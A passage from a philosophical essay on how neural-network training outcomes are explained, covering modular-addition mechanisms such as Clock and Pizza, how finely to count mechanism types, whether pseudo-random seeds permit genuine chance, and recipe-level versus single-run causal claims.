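A skeptic could object that a list of solutions explains nothing. *How to Explain How-Possibly* makes the objection more precise by requiring any account of how-possibly explanations to distinguish showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A network that adds correctly with its embeddings on a line shows that this is possible, but nobody has worked out how the network adds, so its entry in the list is only a description.

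For Pizza, Zhong and colleagues prove that averaging two points on a circle always introduces the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2). Any network that works from the average of a single circle will therefore do poorly on inputs that are nearly opposite on that circle, whatever its other weights are. This explains why Model A failed completely at certain input differences when reduced to one circle, and why it needed more than one.

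But these explanations are constitutive, and the skeptic can fairly reply that they explain little about training. The algebra explains how Pizza can fit the training data and how the architecture can implement it, but not how gradient descent can find it. Some runs did find it, which shows that this is possible but doesn't explain how.

The memory task is simple enough for researchers to explain how training can reach one of its solutions. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a network that stores the number in a single pattern of activity. Their proof depends on a linear network with one number to remember, which shows how difficult it is to give such an explanation.

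A how-possibly explanation also adds more when there was reason to doubt that the solution was possible. In the invented grammar example, few researchers would have doubted that a network could learn the linear rule, so they learn little about network 17 from a demonstration that it can. Pizza was informative because many researchers had come to expect Clock, and because a network with fixed attention seemed to lack the multiplication that Clock requires.

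## Whether two runs have learned different mechanisms or one

Pizza is a separate entry in the catalog only if it is a different mechanism from Clock, and some researchers now argue that it isn't. This matters to all three views because they differ only about cases where runs of one recipe end in different mechanism types. If every run produced the same type, the outcome distribution would contain only that type, and an account of how training reaches it would apply to every network. But whether runs differ in type depends partly on how finely one distinguishes the types.

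### Lumping and splitting

Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that human interests play a part in deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. He was discussing the common view that scientists should split a category if two mechanisms produce its members, and lump two categories together if one mechanism underlies both. Craver pointed out that scientists can apply this rule only if they can already tell whether two mechanisms are the same. No two mechanisms match if they are described in enough detail, but even very different ones match if they are described loosely enough.

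Philosophers of mind have a similar dispute about multiple realization, the claim that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus and a human could both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that such comparisons describe pain in general terms but brains in detail, which makes one state appear to have many mechanisms. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that only differences in how a thing does its job should count. By that standard, a corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings might be two ways of removing a cork, while corkscrews that differ only in color are the same way.

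### One computation behind Clock and Pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention share one mechanism, because they all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem breaks a large modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be split into sums modulo 7 and modulo 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the inputs leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 3. It must therefore be 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. Modulo 13, the inputs leave remainders of 11 and 12. These add up to 23, which leaves a remainder of 10, so the answer must be 10, 23, 36 and so on up to 88. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers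 that leave the same remainder.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset*, a stretch of neighboring numbers on one of the circles the networks use. Neighbors on a circle of frequency f differ by a fixed step d, where f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For frequency 17 and n = 59, the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The five neighboring numbers centered on 7 are therefore 52, 0, 7, 14 and 21.

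In a network with one hidden layer, the computation goes as follows:

1. Each neuron has a frequency f and adds up one wave for each input: cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n) + cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n). The shifts s_A and s_B vary from neuron to neuron.
2. The neuron is active only if this sum is positive. It responds most strongly when a is close to s_A and b is close to s_B on the circle, in which case the correct answer is close to s_A + s_B.
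3. An active neuron changes the score of each possible answer k in proportion to cos(2πf(k − s_A − s_B)/n). This raises the scores of answers near s_A + s_B and lowers those on the far side of the circle.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its neurons and outputs the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors, but each frequency gives it different neighbors. Model A, the Pizza network described earlier, had main frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. If the correct answer is 7, its neighbors are 0 and 14 at frequency 17, 27 and 46 at frequency 3, and 3 and 11 at frequency 44. If the three frequencies counted equally, 7 would score 3 in total. Its neighbor 14 would score 0.994 at frequency 17, but only 0.994 − 0.617 + 0.185 = 0.56 in total.

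McCracken and colleagues also prove that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose it uses m frequencies chosen at random. The correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

This requires 4 frequencies for an even chance of a lead of more than 0.1m when n = 59, and only 6 when n = 590. The exact theorem also needs few subproblems, because n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

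### The evidence and the remaining differences

Neurons of different frequencies look unalike at first because their activity rises and falls at different rates as an input increases. McCracken and colleagues reordered the inputs by their position on each neuron's own circle. Neurons from a Clock network, a Pizza network and a network without attention then all showed a single wave of the same shape. When the team replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves, networks with one to four layers remained accurate across a wide range of settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the proof suggests.

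For n = 66, which does have smaller factors, networks favored frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave approximate cosets, and neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The researchers therefore dropped their original hypothesis that networks learn the exact theorem.

This is good evidence that the networks add with waves, but weaker evidence that they use a distinctive algorithm. Any wave is positive over some stretch of its circle, and the definition allows an approximate coset of almost any length, so a network that adds with waves of several frequencies would fit the description almost automatically. The description rules out a network that has memorized sums. It applies to the networks whose embeddings formed lines or looping curves only if their neurons are also waves.

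Below this level, networks still differ in many ways, including which frequencies they use and how many. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. In transformers with several layers, neurons in later layers also combine waves in a and b with waves in a + b, but simpler networks can work without the combined waves.

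Several of the same researchers then compared the networks' internal geometry. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, consider all first-layer neurons of one frequency together. Suppose each neuron has the same shift φ for both inputs. Writing θ_a for 2πfa/n,

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

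The neurons' inputs then depend on only two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are the coordinates Pizza uses, apart from a factor of two, and the pairs of inputs fill a disc. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons' inputs depend on cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In the published description of Clock, every pair lies on a single circle at this stage, which cannot happen under either assumption about the shifts.

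Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released and found a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text could mean 703 in total. The Clock and Pizza designs had very similar distributions of shifts. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, had a torus rather than a disc.

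The researchers treat the disc and the torus as versions of one structure because adding pairs of coordinates turns the torus into the disc, but that addition discards information. In the disc networks, neurons of one frequency barely respond to pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle, which is Pizza's characteristic weakness, while in the torus networks they respond about equally to all pairs. Clock and Pizza may not be identical either, even with a shared disc in the first layer, because Zhong and colleagues found that the difference between the inputs affected the final scores much less in Model B than in Model A.

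### An earlier dispute about groups

Researchers had already disagreed about how to count mechanisms in the more general task of combining two members of a group. A group is, roughly, a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form one group, and addition modulo n is a simpler one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on this task in *A Toy Model of Universality* and distinguished two hypotheses. Under *strong universality*, similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, while under *weak universality* they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

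Their proposed algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the member that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice Clock's formula.

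Chughtai and colleagues found that the seed affected which of a group's basic representations a network used. They trained networks on rearrangements of five objects with 50 different seeds. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The most common representations were a one-dimensional one, which tracks whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and a particular four-dimensional one. No network learned the six-dimensional representation. The researchers concluded that the results support weak universality but not strong universality.

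In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, neurons work with cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all rearrangements that put object 1 in position 5. A typical neuron gets one signal from each input, and the two signals cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer.

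Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. However, they found no sign that networks store or multiply the matrices, except for the representation that distinguishes odd from even numbers of swaps. Across 228 networks, the activity of over 99% of neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value also reduced the loss, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account does not.

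The number of types depends on which account is used. Neurons that use the cosets of one subgroup can line up with different representations in different runs. Stander and colleagues observe that these would count as different circuits under the matrix account, even though they behave the same way. So the two accounts could disagree about whether two runs share a type without any disagreement about the runs' weights.

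Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) took a step toward combining the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They used their explanation to prove that accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account and conjecture that networks will learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, a later paper by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, supports this for the rotations and reflections of polygons.

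### The same algorithm in 154 or 254 neurons

Networks that share an algorithm can still differ in how many neurons carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, which computes a signal for each neuron and turns it into weight changes. Under some rules, the networks only memorized the training sums. Every rule that led to correct answers on new sums produced the same wave-based algorithm, but these rules differed greatly in how they spread it across the neurons.

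Sager and colleagues measured this spread from a_j, the overall size of the weights leading out of neuron j:

effective number of neurons = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

If two of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the others have none, the result is 2²/2 = 2. If the sizes are 2, 1, 1 and 0, it is 4²/6 ≈ 2.7, so the measure is not a literal count. With the standard optimizer Adam, the effective number was about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of equal size raised it to about 254. The effective number varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 5 neurons under Adam and less than 1 with equal signals.

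Whether these networks share an algorithm also depends on how closely one compares them. Waves in a + b − c explained 57% of the variation in scores for the Adam networks and 42% for the networks with equal signals. But in both cases, the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out sum. The scores of networks trained with different rules correlated at 0.43 to 0.47, about the same as for two Adam networks with different seeds (0.45). The learning rule therefore adds little to the score differences that seeds already produce.

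The number of effective neurons did affect how the networks responded when the researchers altered them. Networks with about 254 coped better with random deletions. When the researchers removed the least important neurons first, networks with about 154 stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of their neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the others. The networks with about 154 also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data rather than 1,540, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle. An explanation of these results has to distinguish between the two groups, even though an explanation of addition can treat them as the same.

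### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can also find different mechanisms in two networks because their methods allow more than one explanation of each network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

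Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits within the network reproduced its behavior perfectly, and that a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network's activations. Both algorithms perfectly passed the standard causal test, in which researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then check that the outputs still agree. Each algorithm also fitted several groups of neurons.

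Philosophers often accept several explanations of one thing when each answers a different question. Méloux and colleagues held both the behavior and the standards of explanation fixed, so the explanations they compared can't be reconciled that way. If one network can pass the test for two algorithms, finding one algorithm in network 17 and the other in network 18 doesn't show that the networks differ in mechanism.

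The same problem occurs in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy sequences. For example, after reading "A B C D" and later "A B C", a model should predict "D". The researchers used an automated method that removes connections with little effect on the output. They ran it three times on each model for each of five sets of words, four of which contained words of different frequencies, and obtained 75 circuits.

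Circuits with different connections may still reflect the same mechanism. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but connections found only with one set of words also helped with the other. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on one set of words gave different circuits. A model often has several routes for the same information, so small differences can determine which route the method keeps.

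The researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and their method correctly found different mechanisms there. Their tests could still have missed very small effects or specialization inside individual components. Before attributing a difference between the circuits of two networks with different seeds to training, a researcher should check how much the circuits vary when extracted repeatedly from one network.

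### How coarse a type should be

One proposal, close to Shapiro's point about corkscrews, is to make each type as coarse as the behavior being explained allows. Two networks then share a type if their remaining differences don't affect that behavior, and OOD tests help show whether they do. This works well for grammar. Linear and hierarchical networks answer the question about the singing bird differently, so an explanation of those answers has to treat them as different types. Two hierarchical networks with different attention heads can share a type as long as they keep giving the same answers.

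Modular addition shows why outputs alone aren't enough to tell two mechanisms apart. When n = 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so once a network answers all of them correctly, there are no new inputs to test it on. A table of all the sums would give the same outputs as Pizza, yet it is clearly a different mechanism. The proposal therefore has to mean the coarsest description of the parts and their organization that still explains the behavior. Waves explain how a network trained on some sums can answer the rest, which a table can't do unless it already contains those answers.

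OOD tests also give better evidence that two runs learned different mechanisms than that they learned the same one, because networks that agree on one test may disagree on another. But different scores do not always mean different mechanisms. The BERT copies, for example, might all use one shortcut to different degrees.

The behavior of interest need not be an ordinary answer, and different behaviors can call for different types:

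| Behavior to explain | Difference that matters |
|---|---|
| Forming a question from "The bird that can sing has flown" | Linear or hierarchical rule |
| Correct answers to new modular sums | Waves or memorized sums |
| Errors on nearly opposite inputs after removing all but one circle | Whether the network works from the average of its inputs |
| Accuracy after losing neurons | How evenly the neurons share the work |
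| Errors after small, deliberate changes to the embeddings | Which frequencies the network uses |

The last row draws on *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, which found that efficient attacks on modular-addition networks target the frequencies those networks use. This suggests that the choice of frequencies matters.

The proposal makes types relative to a question, as Craver suggested, but once the question is chosen, whether two runs share a type depends on the networks. If the question is how networks add correctly, runs that all use waves share one type, and there is no split to explain. If the question is why an attack works on one network but not another, differences between seeds matter again, and we can ask why Model A used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. In the question-formation task, the choice of types is more limited, because any type broad enough to include both linear and hierarchical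 networks would leave out the difference that explains their answers.

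## Whether an outcome fixed by a pseudo-random seed can be a matter of chance

Once researchers have sorted networks into types, the distribution view assigns each type a probability, such as the 20% for linear networks in the invented example. But anyone who reruns seed 17 under the right conditions gets network 17 again. Railton held that chance cannot explain what does not happen by chance, so defenders of the distribution view must explain what the 20% measures.

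### How a seed fixes a run

A pseudo-random generator stores numbers, called its state, and applies a fixed rule to them to produce each number a program requests. *Pseudorandom numbers*, a page in the documentation for the numerical computing library JAX, explains that the results are not truly random because each one is a deterministic function of the state left by the previous one.

A toy generator might use this rule:

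xₙ₊₁ = (5xₙ + 3) mod 16

With seed 7, the first number is 6, because 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. The next numbers are 1, 8, 11 and 10. Seed 8 starts with 11, 10, 5 and 12. A program can divide these numbers by 16 to get fractions between 0 and 1, then rescale the fractions into initial weights. This generator starts to repeat after 16 numbers. The generator that the JAX documentation describes for NumPy, another numerical library, has a state of 624 integers and repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers.

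The seed fixes the final network only if every later calculation also comes out the same. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a language model whose training outsiders can check step by step, notes that graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts and that different hardware combines the parts in different orders.

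A difference in results between two machines doesn't by itself make training unpredictable, because each machine may still repeat its own results exactly. Training is nondeterministic when the same machine, program and seed can give different results. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, some fast versions of attention compute gradients with operations whose order can vary from run to run. PyTorch can also time several algorithms and keep the fastest, so noise in the timing can change which one a run uses.

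PyTorch has a setting that requires deterministic algorithms and raises an error when an operation doesn't have one. The setting often slows training, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that it guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform.

Without such settings, the same seed may produce different networks. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a very different final model. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), they also found that initial weights, data order and low-level library operations all had similar effects on the results. Even this nondeterminism need not involve chance in the philosophers' sense, because the timing of operations on a chip presumably has physical causes.

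### Identical reruns and different seeds

Runs can differ greatly even without variation from hardware. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained networks with 26 million weights on an artificial language. Each document gives an item a value, repeats that value several times, changes it once and ends with a query for the current value. The rules "choose the most recent value" and "choose the rarest value" therefore give the same answer on every training document.

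To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value became rare and the new one common, without changing the correct answer. A network that relies on rarity should then shift toward the old value. They trained three seeds at each of 25 settings, which varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last change and the question. All 75 networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on ordinary documents.

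In 13 of the 25 settings, networks trained from the three seeds differed by more than 0.3 in the share of edited documents on which they shifted toward the old value. In the most extreme setting, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. With 400 test documents, the standard error was about 0.025, so the choice of documents cannot account for differences this large.

Liao and Liang also retrained one setting with the same seed, and the training loss matched to every recorded digit at all 88 logged steps. They conclude that numerical nondeterminism contributed nothing to the differences between seeds. The check covered only one setting, but such a long exact match would be very unlikely if the arithmetic varied between runs. They still describe the result of a single run as a draw from a distribution, which is a natural description for a statistician but puzzling if the seed had already determined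 the result.

### The case against chance

Lewis thought that chance and determinism could not be reconciled. "It can't be done", he wrote (quoted in Glynn, 2010, *Deterministic Chance*). He applied this even to "deterministic enclaves" in an otherwise chancy world (Loewer, 2001, *Determinism and Chance*). A computer that trains networks in deterministic mode is nearly such an enclave, whatever quantum mechanics implies about the rest of the world.

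Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, gives a fuller argument. A number counts as a chance only if it has the right connections to other things, including rational belief, possibility and the laws of nature. Schaffer argues that in a deterministic world only 0 and 1 have them. The connection to belief is Lewis's Principal Principle, which in one form reads:

C(p | H and L) = Ch(p)

Here Ch(p) is the chance of p at some time, and C is the degree of belief a reasonable person would have in p given the complete history up to that time, H, and the laws, L. Let p be the claim that network 17 will follow the linear rule, and let the time be just before the first training step. H then includes the recipe, the seed and the state of the machine. H and L together entail p, so a reasonable person who knew both would be certain of p. The chance of p is therefore 1, not 0.2.

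The other two connections lead to the same result. If network 17 had some chance of becoming hierarchical, it would have to become hierarchical in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to that moment, and there is no such world. Chances also have to follow from the history and the laws, and when the laws are deterministic, the only chances that follow are zero and one.

This argument leaves room for chance before anyone picks the seed. If a researcher chose seeds by measuring radioactive decay, and a fifth of the available seeds led to linear networks, the chance of getting a linear network could be 0.2 until the measurement, even by Lewis's standards. But this does not apply to researchers who use seeds 0 to 99.

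On Schaffer's view, the 0.2 for network 17 can only express someone's uncertainty. List and Pivato (2015), who disagree with Schaffer, illustrate such uncertainty in *Emergent Chance* with a viewer halfway through an old recording of a football match. The viewer might be two-thirds confident that one team will win, although the result was settled long ago. List and Pivato call a probability purely epistemic if complete information about the past would turn it into 0 or 1. Knowing the seed and the state of the machine would do this to the 0.2.

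But uncertainty cannot explain the 80–20 split, which would have been the same whatever anyone expected. Loewer makes the same point about ice in warm water. Statistical mechanics uses probabilities to explain why the ice melts, but it would melt whatever anyone believed about its molecules. Something objective must explain the split, even if it isn't chance.

### Chance in the best summary of events

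One reply uses Lewis's own theory of laws against his conclusion. In this theory, the laws of nature belong to the best summary of everything that happens. The best summary balances simplicity, informativeness and giving a high probability to what actually happened. A chance is any probability that this summary contains.

Loewer applies this to classical statistical mechanics, whose basic laws of motion are deterministic. A list of every particle's exact starting position and velocity would be accurate but far too complex. It is much simpler to say that the universe began in a certain orderly condition, with a uniform probability distribution over the exact states compatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains that, on this view, the distribution counts as a law because it improves the summary. Frigg and Hoefer (2015) also argue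 in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics* that chances grounded in the pattern of events are compatible with determinism.

For neural networks, a summary could include the statement that a generator's numbers behave like independent draws from the distribution named in the recipe. Combined with the update rule, this would imply the 80–20 split and the splits for many other recipes. It is a better candidate for a law than "this recipe gives 20% linear networks", which covers a hundred events in one laboratory. Frigg and Hoefer are fairly permissive about which rules qualify. In work that List and Pivato quote, they would admit probability rules from genetics and mechanical engineering alongside those of microphysics.

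### Chance at a level of description

Glynn defends such higher-level chances by arguing that chance is relative to a level of description. Suppose two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for both shape and color. Under Mendel's laws, each of their offspring has a 0.25 chance of inheriting a matching pair of genes for shape and a matching pair for color. Biologists make no assumption about whether the underlying physics is deterministic, and the chance under Mendel's laws would still be 0.25 if it were. Glynn can accept that the chance is 0 or 1 relative to deterministic fundamental laws, which is what Schaffer's argument shows.

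List and Pivato show that branching can appear at a higher level even when there is none at the lower level. In their example, a system's exact state is a real number that follows one of five deterministic paths. Rounding each number to the nearest integer makes all five paths look identical up to time 9, after which they diverge. Someone who describes the system in whole numbers therefore finds one past with several possible futures.

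Qin and colleagues' runs on the original question-formation dataset are a rough example, since all of them passed through a linear stage and only some moved beyond it. The runs have much the same past but different futures if one records only the loss and the OOD accuracy, although their weights differed from the start.

A skeptic could object that leaving out the weights just ignores something the researcher could look up. List and Pivato answer that combining a higher-level outcome with a lower-level history is a category mistake, because higher-level probabilities are defined only for higher-level descriptions. This is a reasonable defense of the distribution view for questions about runs of a recipe in general. But explaining why network 17 is linear and network 18 is not requires a difference between them that the higher-level description leaves out.

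Branching also shows only that several outcomes are possible at the higher level. It doesn't explain why the probability of getting a linear network should be 0.2 rather than 0.5.

### Interleaved seeds and separate regions

The *method of arbitrary functions* explains where such a number could come from. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, illustrates it with a wheel of fortune that has equal red and black sections. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops, but a slightly faster spin can change the result from red to black. Within any small range of speeds, about half lead to red. Strevens calls this property *microconstancy* and the proportion, here one half, the *strike ratio*. Two people who spin the wheel at different speeds will both get red about half the time, as long as neither favors very narrow bands of speed.

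In the grammar example, the initial weights play the part of the spin. For simplicity, suppose that one number x between 0 and 1 summarizes them, and that the data order is fixed. The share of hierarchical networks is then:

P(hierarchical) = ∫ f(x) h(x) dx

Here f is the density from which the program draws x, and h(x) is 1 if training from x gives a hierarchical network and 0 if it gives a linear one. If the linear starting points are finely interleaved, they might occupy the first fifth of every strip of width 0.01. If they fill a single region, they might be all the points below 0.2. The table gives the share of hierarchical networks in each case:

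| Density f(x) | Linear points interleaved | Linear points all below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 80% | 80% |
| 2x (favors high values) | 80.2% | 96% |
| 2(1 − x) (favors low values) | 79.8% | 64% |

With interleaving, the density hardly matters. If its slope never exceeds M in absolute value and the strips have width w, the share stays within Mw/4 of 80%, which is half a percentage point here. A density with spikes on the linear strips could still produce almost any share, so Strevens requires the density to be smooth over small ranges, but nothing more specific about its shape. With a single linear region, the 80% depends as much on the initialization scheme as on training. Rosenthal proposes a similar account of probability, in which the proportion of initial states leading to an outcome must be about the same in every region that isn't too small.

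For real networks, the argument needs a stronger assumption than the one-number example suggests. Suppose a program draws a million initial weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is almost always close to 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Raising the standard deviation of the weights by 1% moves the typical length to 20.2, so the two settings almost never produce weights in the same region. The 80% figure would stay the same only if the same fine mixture extended across both regions.

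A researcher could look for interleaving by slightly altering network 17's initial weights many times and training each version on the same batches. If about 80% of the new networks were hierarchical, the two outcomes would be finely mixed at that scale. If nearly all were linear, network 17 probably started well inside a region of initial weights that lead to linear networks.

The generator itself does some mixing, because a good one gives neighboring seeds unrelated initial weights. Linear seeds should therefore be scattered among the whole numbers even if linear starting points fill one region. Seeds 0 to 99 and seeds 5,000 to 5,099 should then give similar splits under one initialization scheme, but another scheme could give a very different split. Strevens would call the 20% in this case a *derived* probability, because it depends on a probability distribution over the starting points.

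Philosophers disagree about where the distribution over starting points comes from. Strevens relies on the frequencies of actual starting conditions and the physical facts that keep those frequencies smooth, while Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, relies on reasonable initial degrees of belief. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for roulette wheels, because the training recipe specifies the distribution and programmers design the pseudo-random generator to imitate it.

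### Frequencies without chance

If Schaffer is right that none of these numbers is a chance, the 20% can still be a proportion of possible runs. A program that accepts any 32-bit seed allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, runs of one recipe. With deterministic settings, a definite number of those runs end in linear networks. A hundred runs chosen without regard to their outcomes can estimate the proportion.

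The split can still be explained in much the same way, because changing the training sentences would still change which rule many seeds lead to, and so the proportion of networks that learn each rule. But Railton's explanation of network 17 fails, because it requires the run itself to have had a probability of 0.2.

The choice of population also matters. If it contains only the hundred seeds that the researcher ran, the 20% is exact, but it might be a fluke. Strevens describes an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls that happens to yield 90% red in 10,000 draws. We should be able to use a probability to infer what would probably have happened in another long series, and we can't use the 90% that way. Likewise, if 30% of all possible seeds led to linear networks, a hundred runs could occasionally yield only 20 linear networks. A researcher who explained why this recipe favors the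 hierarchical rule so strongly would then partly be explaining an accident of sampling.

### Tuned and selected seeds

Strevens also considers a trickster who controls the wheel so finely that it lands on red 75% of the time. The wheel is still microconstant, but its strike ratio no longer predicts the results, because the trickster's spins cluster in narrow bands of speed. Strevens concludes that red has no microconstant probability on such spins, though it may have a derived probability of about 0.75.

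Researchers who choose among seeds by their results are in a similar position. Their choice changes the odds of getting a particular rule only if the selection criterion is related to the rule. Suppose the company trains three networks and keeps the one that does best on sentences like the one about the singing bird. It would get a linear network less than 1% of the time, because all three would have to be linear. If it chose by accuracy on ordinary questions, the figure would stay at 20%, because all the networks answer those perfectly.

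*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a real case in which this relation was weak. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on a validation set. Switching from a basic linear probe to the best design reduced test loss more than 13 times as much as choosing the best validation seed instead of the median one. Another seed often did much better on the test data than the one they kept.

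Reporting only the best seeds can still distort published results. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect on 1,965 datasets using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, reporting the best of 5 seeds instead of the average raised the score by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. For logistic regression the increase was zero, because its loss has a single lowest point that training reaches from every seed.

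Selecting the seed can also defeat the purpose of using random numbers in differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit what anyone can learn from the network about a particular person's data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) warns that choosing the seed by a criterion an attacker knows breaks the privacy guarantee, because it leaves the attacker less uncertain about the noise. A purely epistemic probability meets much of the user's need here, since the noise can come from a deterministic program as long as the attacker cannot work out the seed.

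If the company discarded every linear network, that selection explains why its writing tool contains a hierarchical one, which the original distribution can't explain. The selection doesn't explain how that network came to be hierarchical, because the network would have learned the same rule even if the company had discarded it.

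## Claims about one run and claims about a training recipe

Suppose researchers change their training data and more of their networks learn the hierarchical rule. The claim that data like these lead networks to learn the rule is about a training recipe. The claim that these data led a particular network to learn it is about one run, and it can be false even when the claim about the recipe is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about how general and singular causal claims like these are related. Neural networks are an unusually good test case because researchers can repeat a run and change only the data.

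### Ten seeds under two recipes

In this invented example, recipe B replaces some of recipe A's copied sentences with center-embedded ones, which favor the hierarchical rule. Each new sentence takes the place of an old one, so a given seed produces the same initial weights and the same order of examples under both recipes. H stands for a hierarchical network and L for a linear one:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Hierarchical |
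|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | H | L | H | H | L | H | L | H | L | H | 6 of 10 |
| Recipe B | H | H | H | L | H | H | L | H | H | H | 8 of 10 |

A difference of two networks in ten could easily be due to chance, so suppose that the same proportions hold across all possible seeds. Recipe B then raises the probability of a hierarchical network from 0.6 to 0.8. But the change turned the network from seed 4 from hierarchical to linear. It turned those from seeds 2, 5 and 9 from linear to hierarchical and did not change the rule in the other six.

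The totals alone don't show any of this, because they would still be 6 and 8 if the change had turned two seeds hierarchical and none linear, or four hierarchical and two linear. Researchers who ran recipe A on one set of seeds and recipe B on another could not tell these cases apart.

### One kind of causation or two

Sober (1984), in *Two Concepts of Cause*, distinguishes property causation, in which a factor raises the probability of an effect in a population, from token causation, which involves an actual physical connection between two particular events. Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* includes Sober's fuller statement of the general kind. A factor C is a positive cause of E in a population if

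P(E | C and Bᵢ) > P(E | not C and Bᵢ) for every background Bᵢ

Each background is one complete combination of the other relevant factors. Sober also mentions a more plausible version, in which C must raise the probability for at least one individual and lower it for none.

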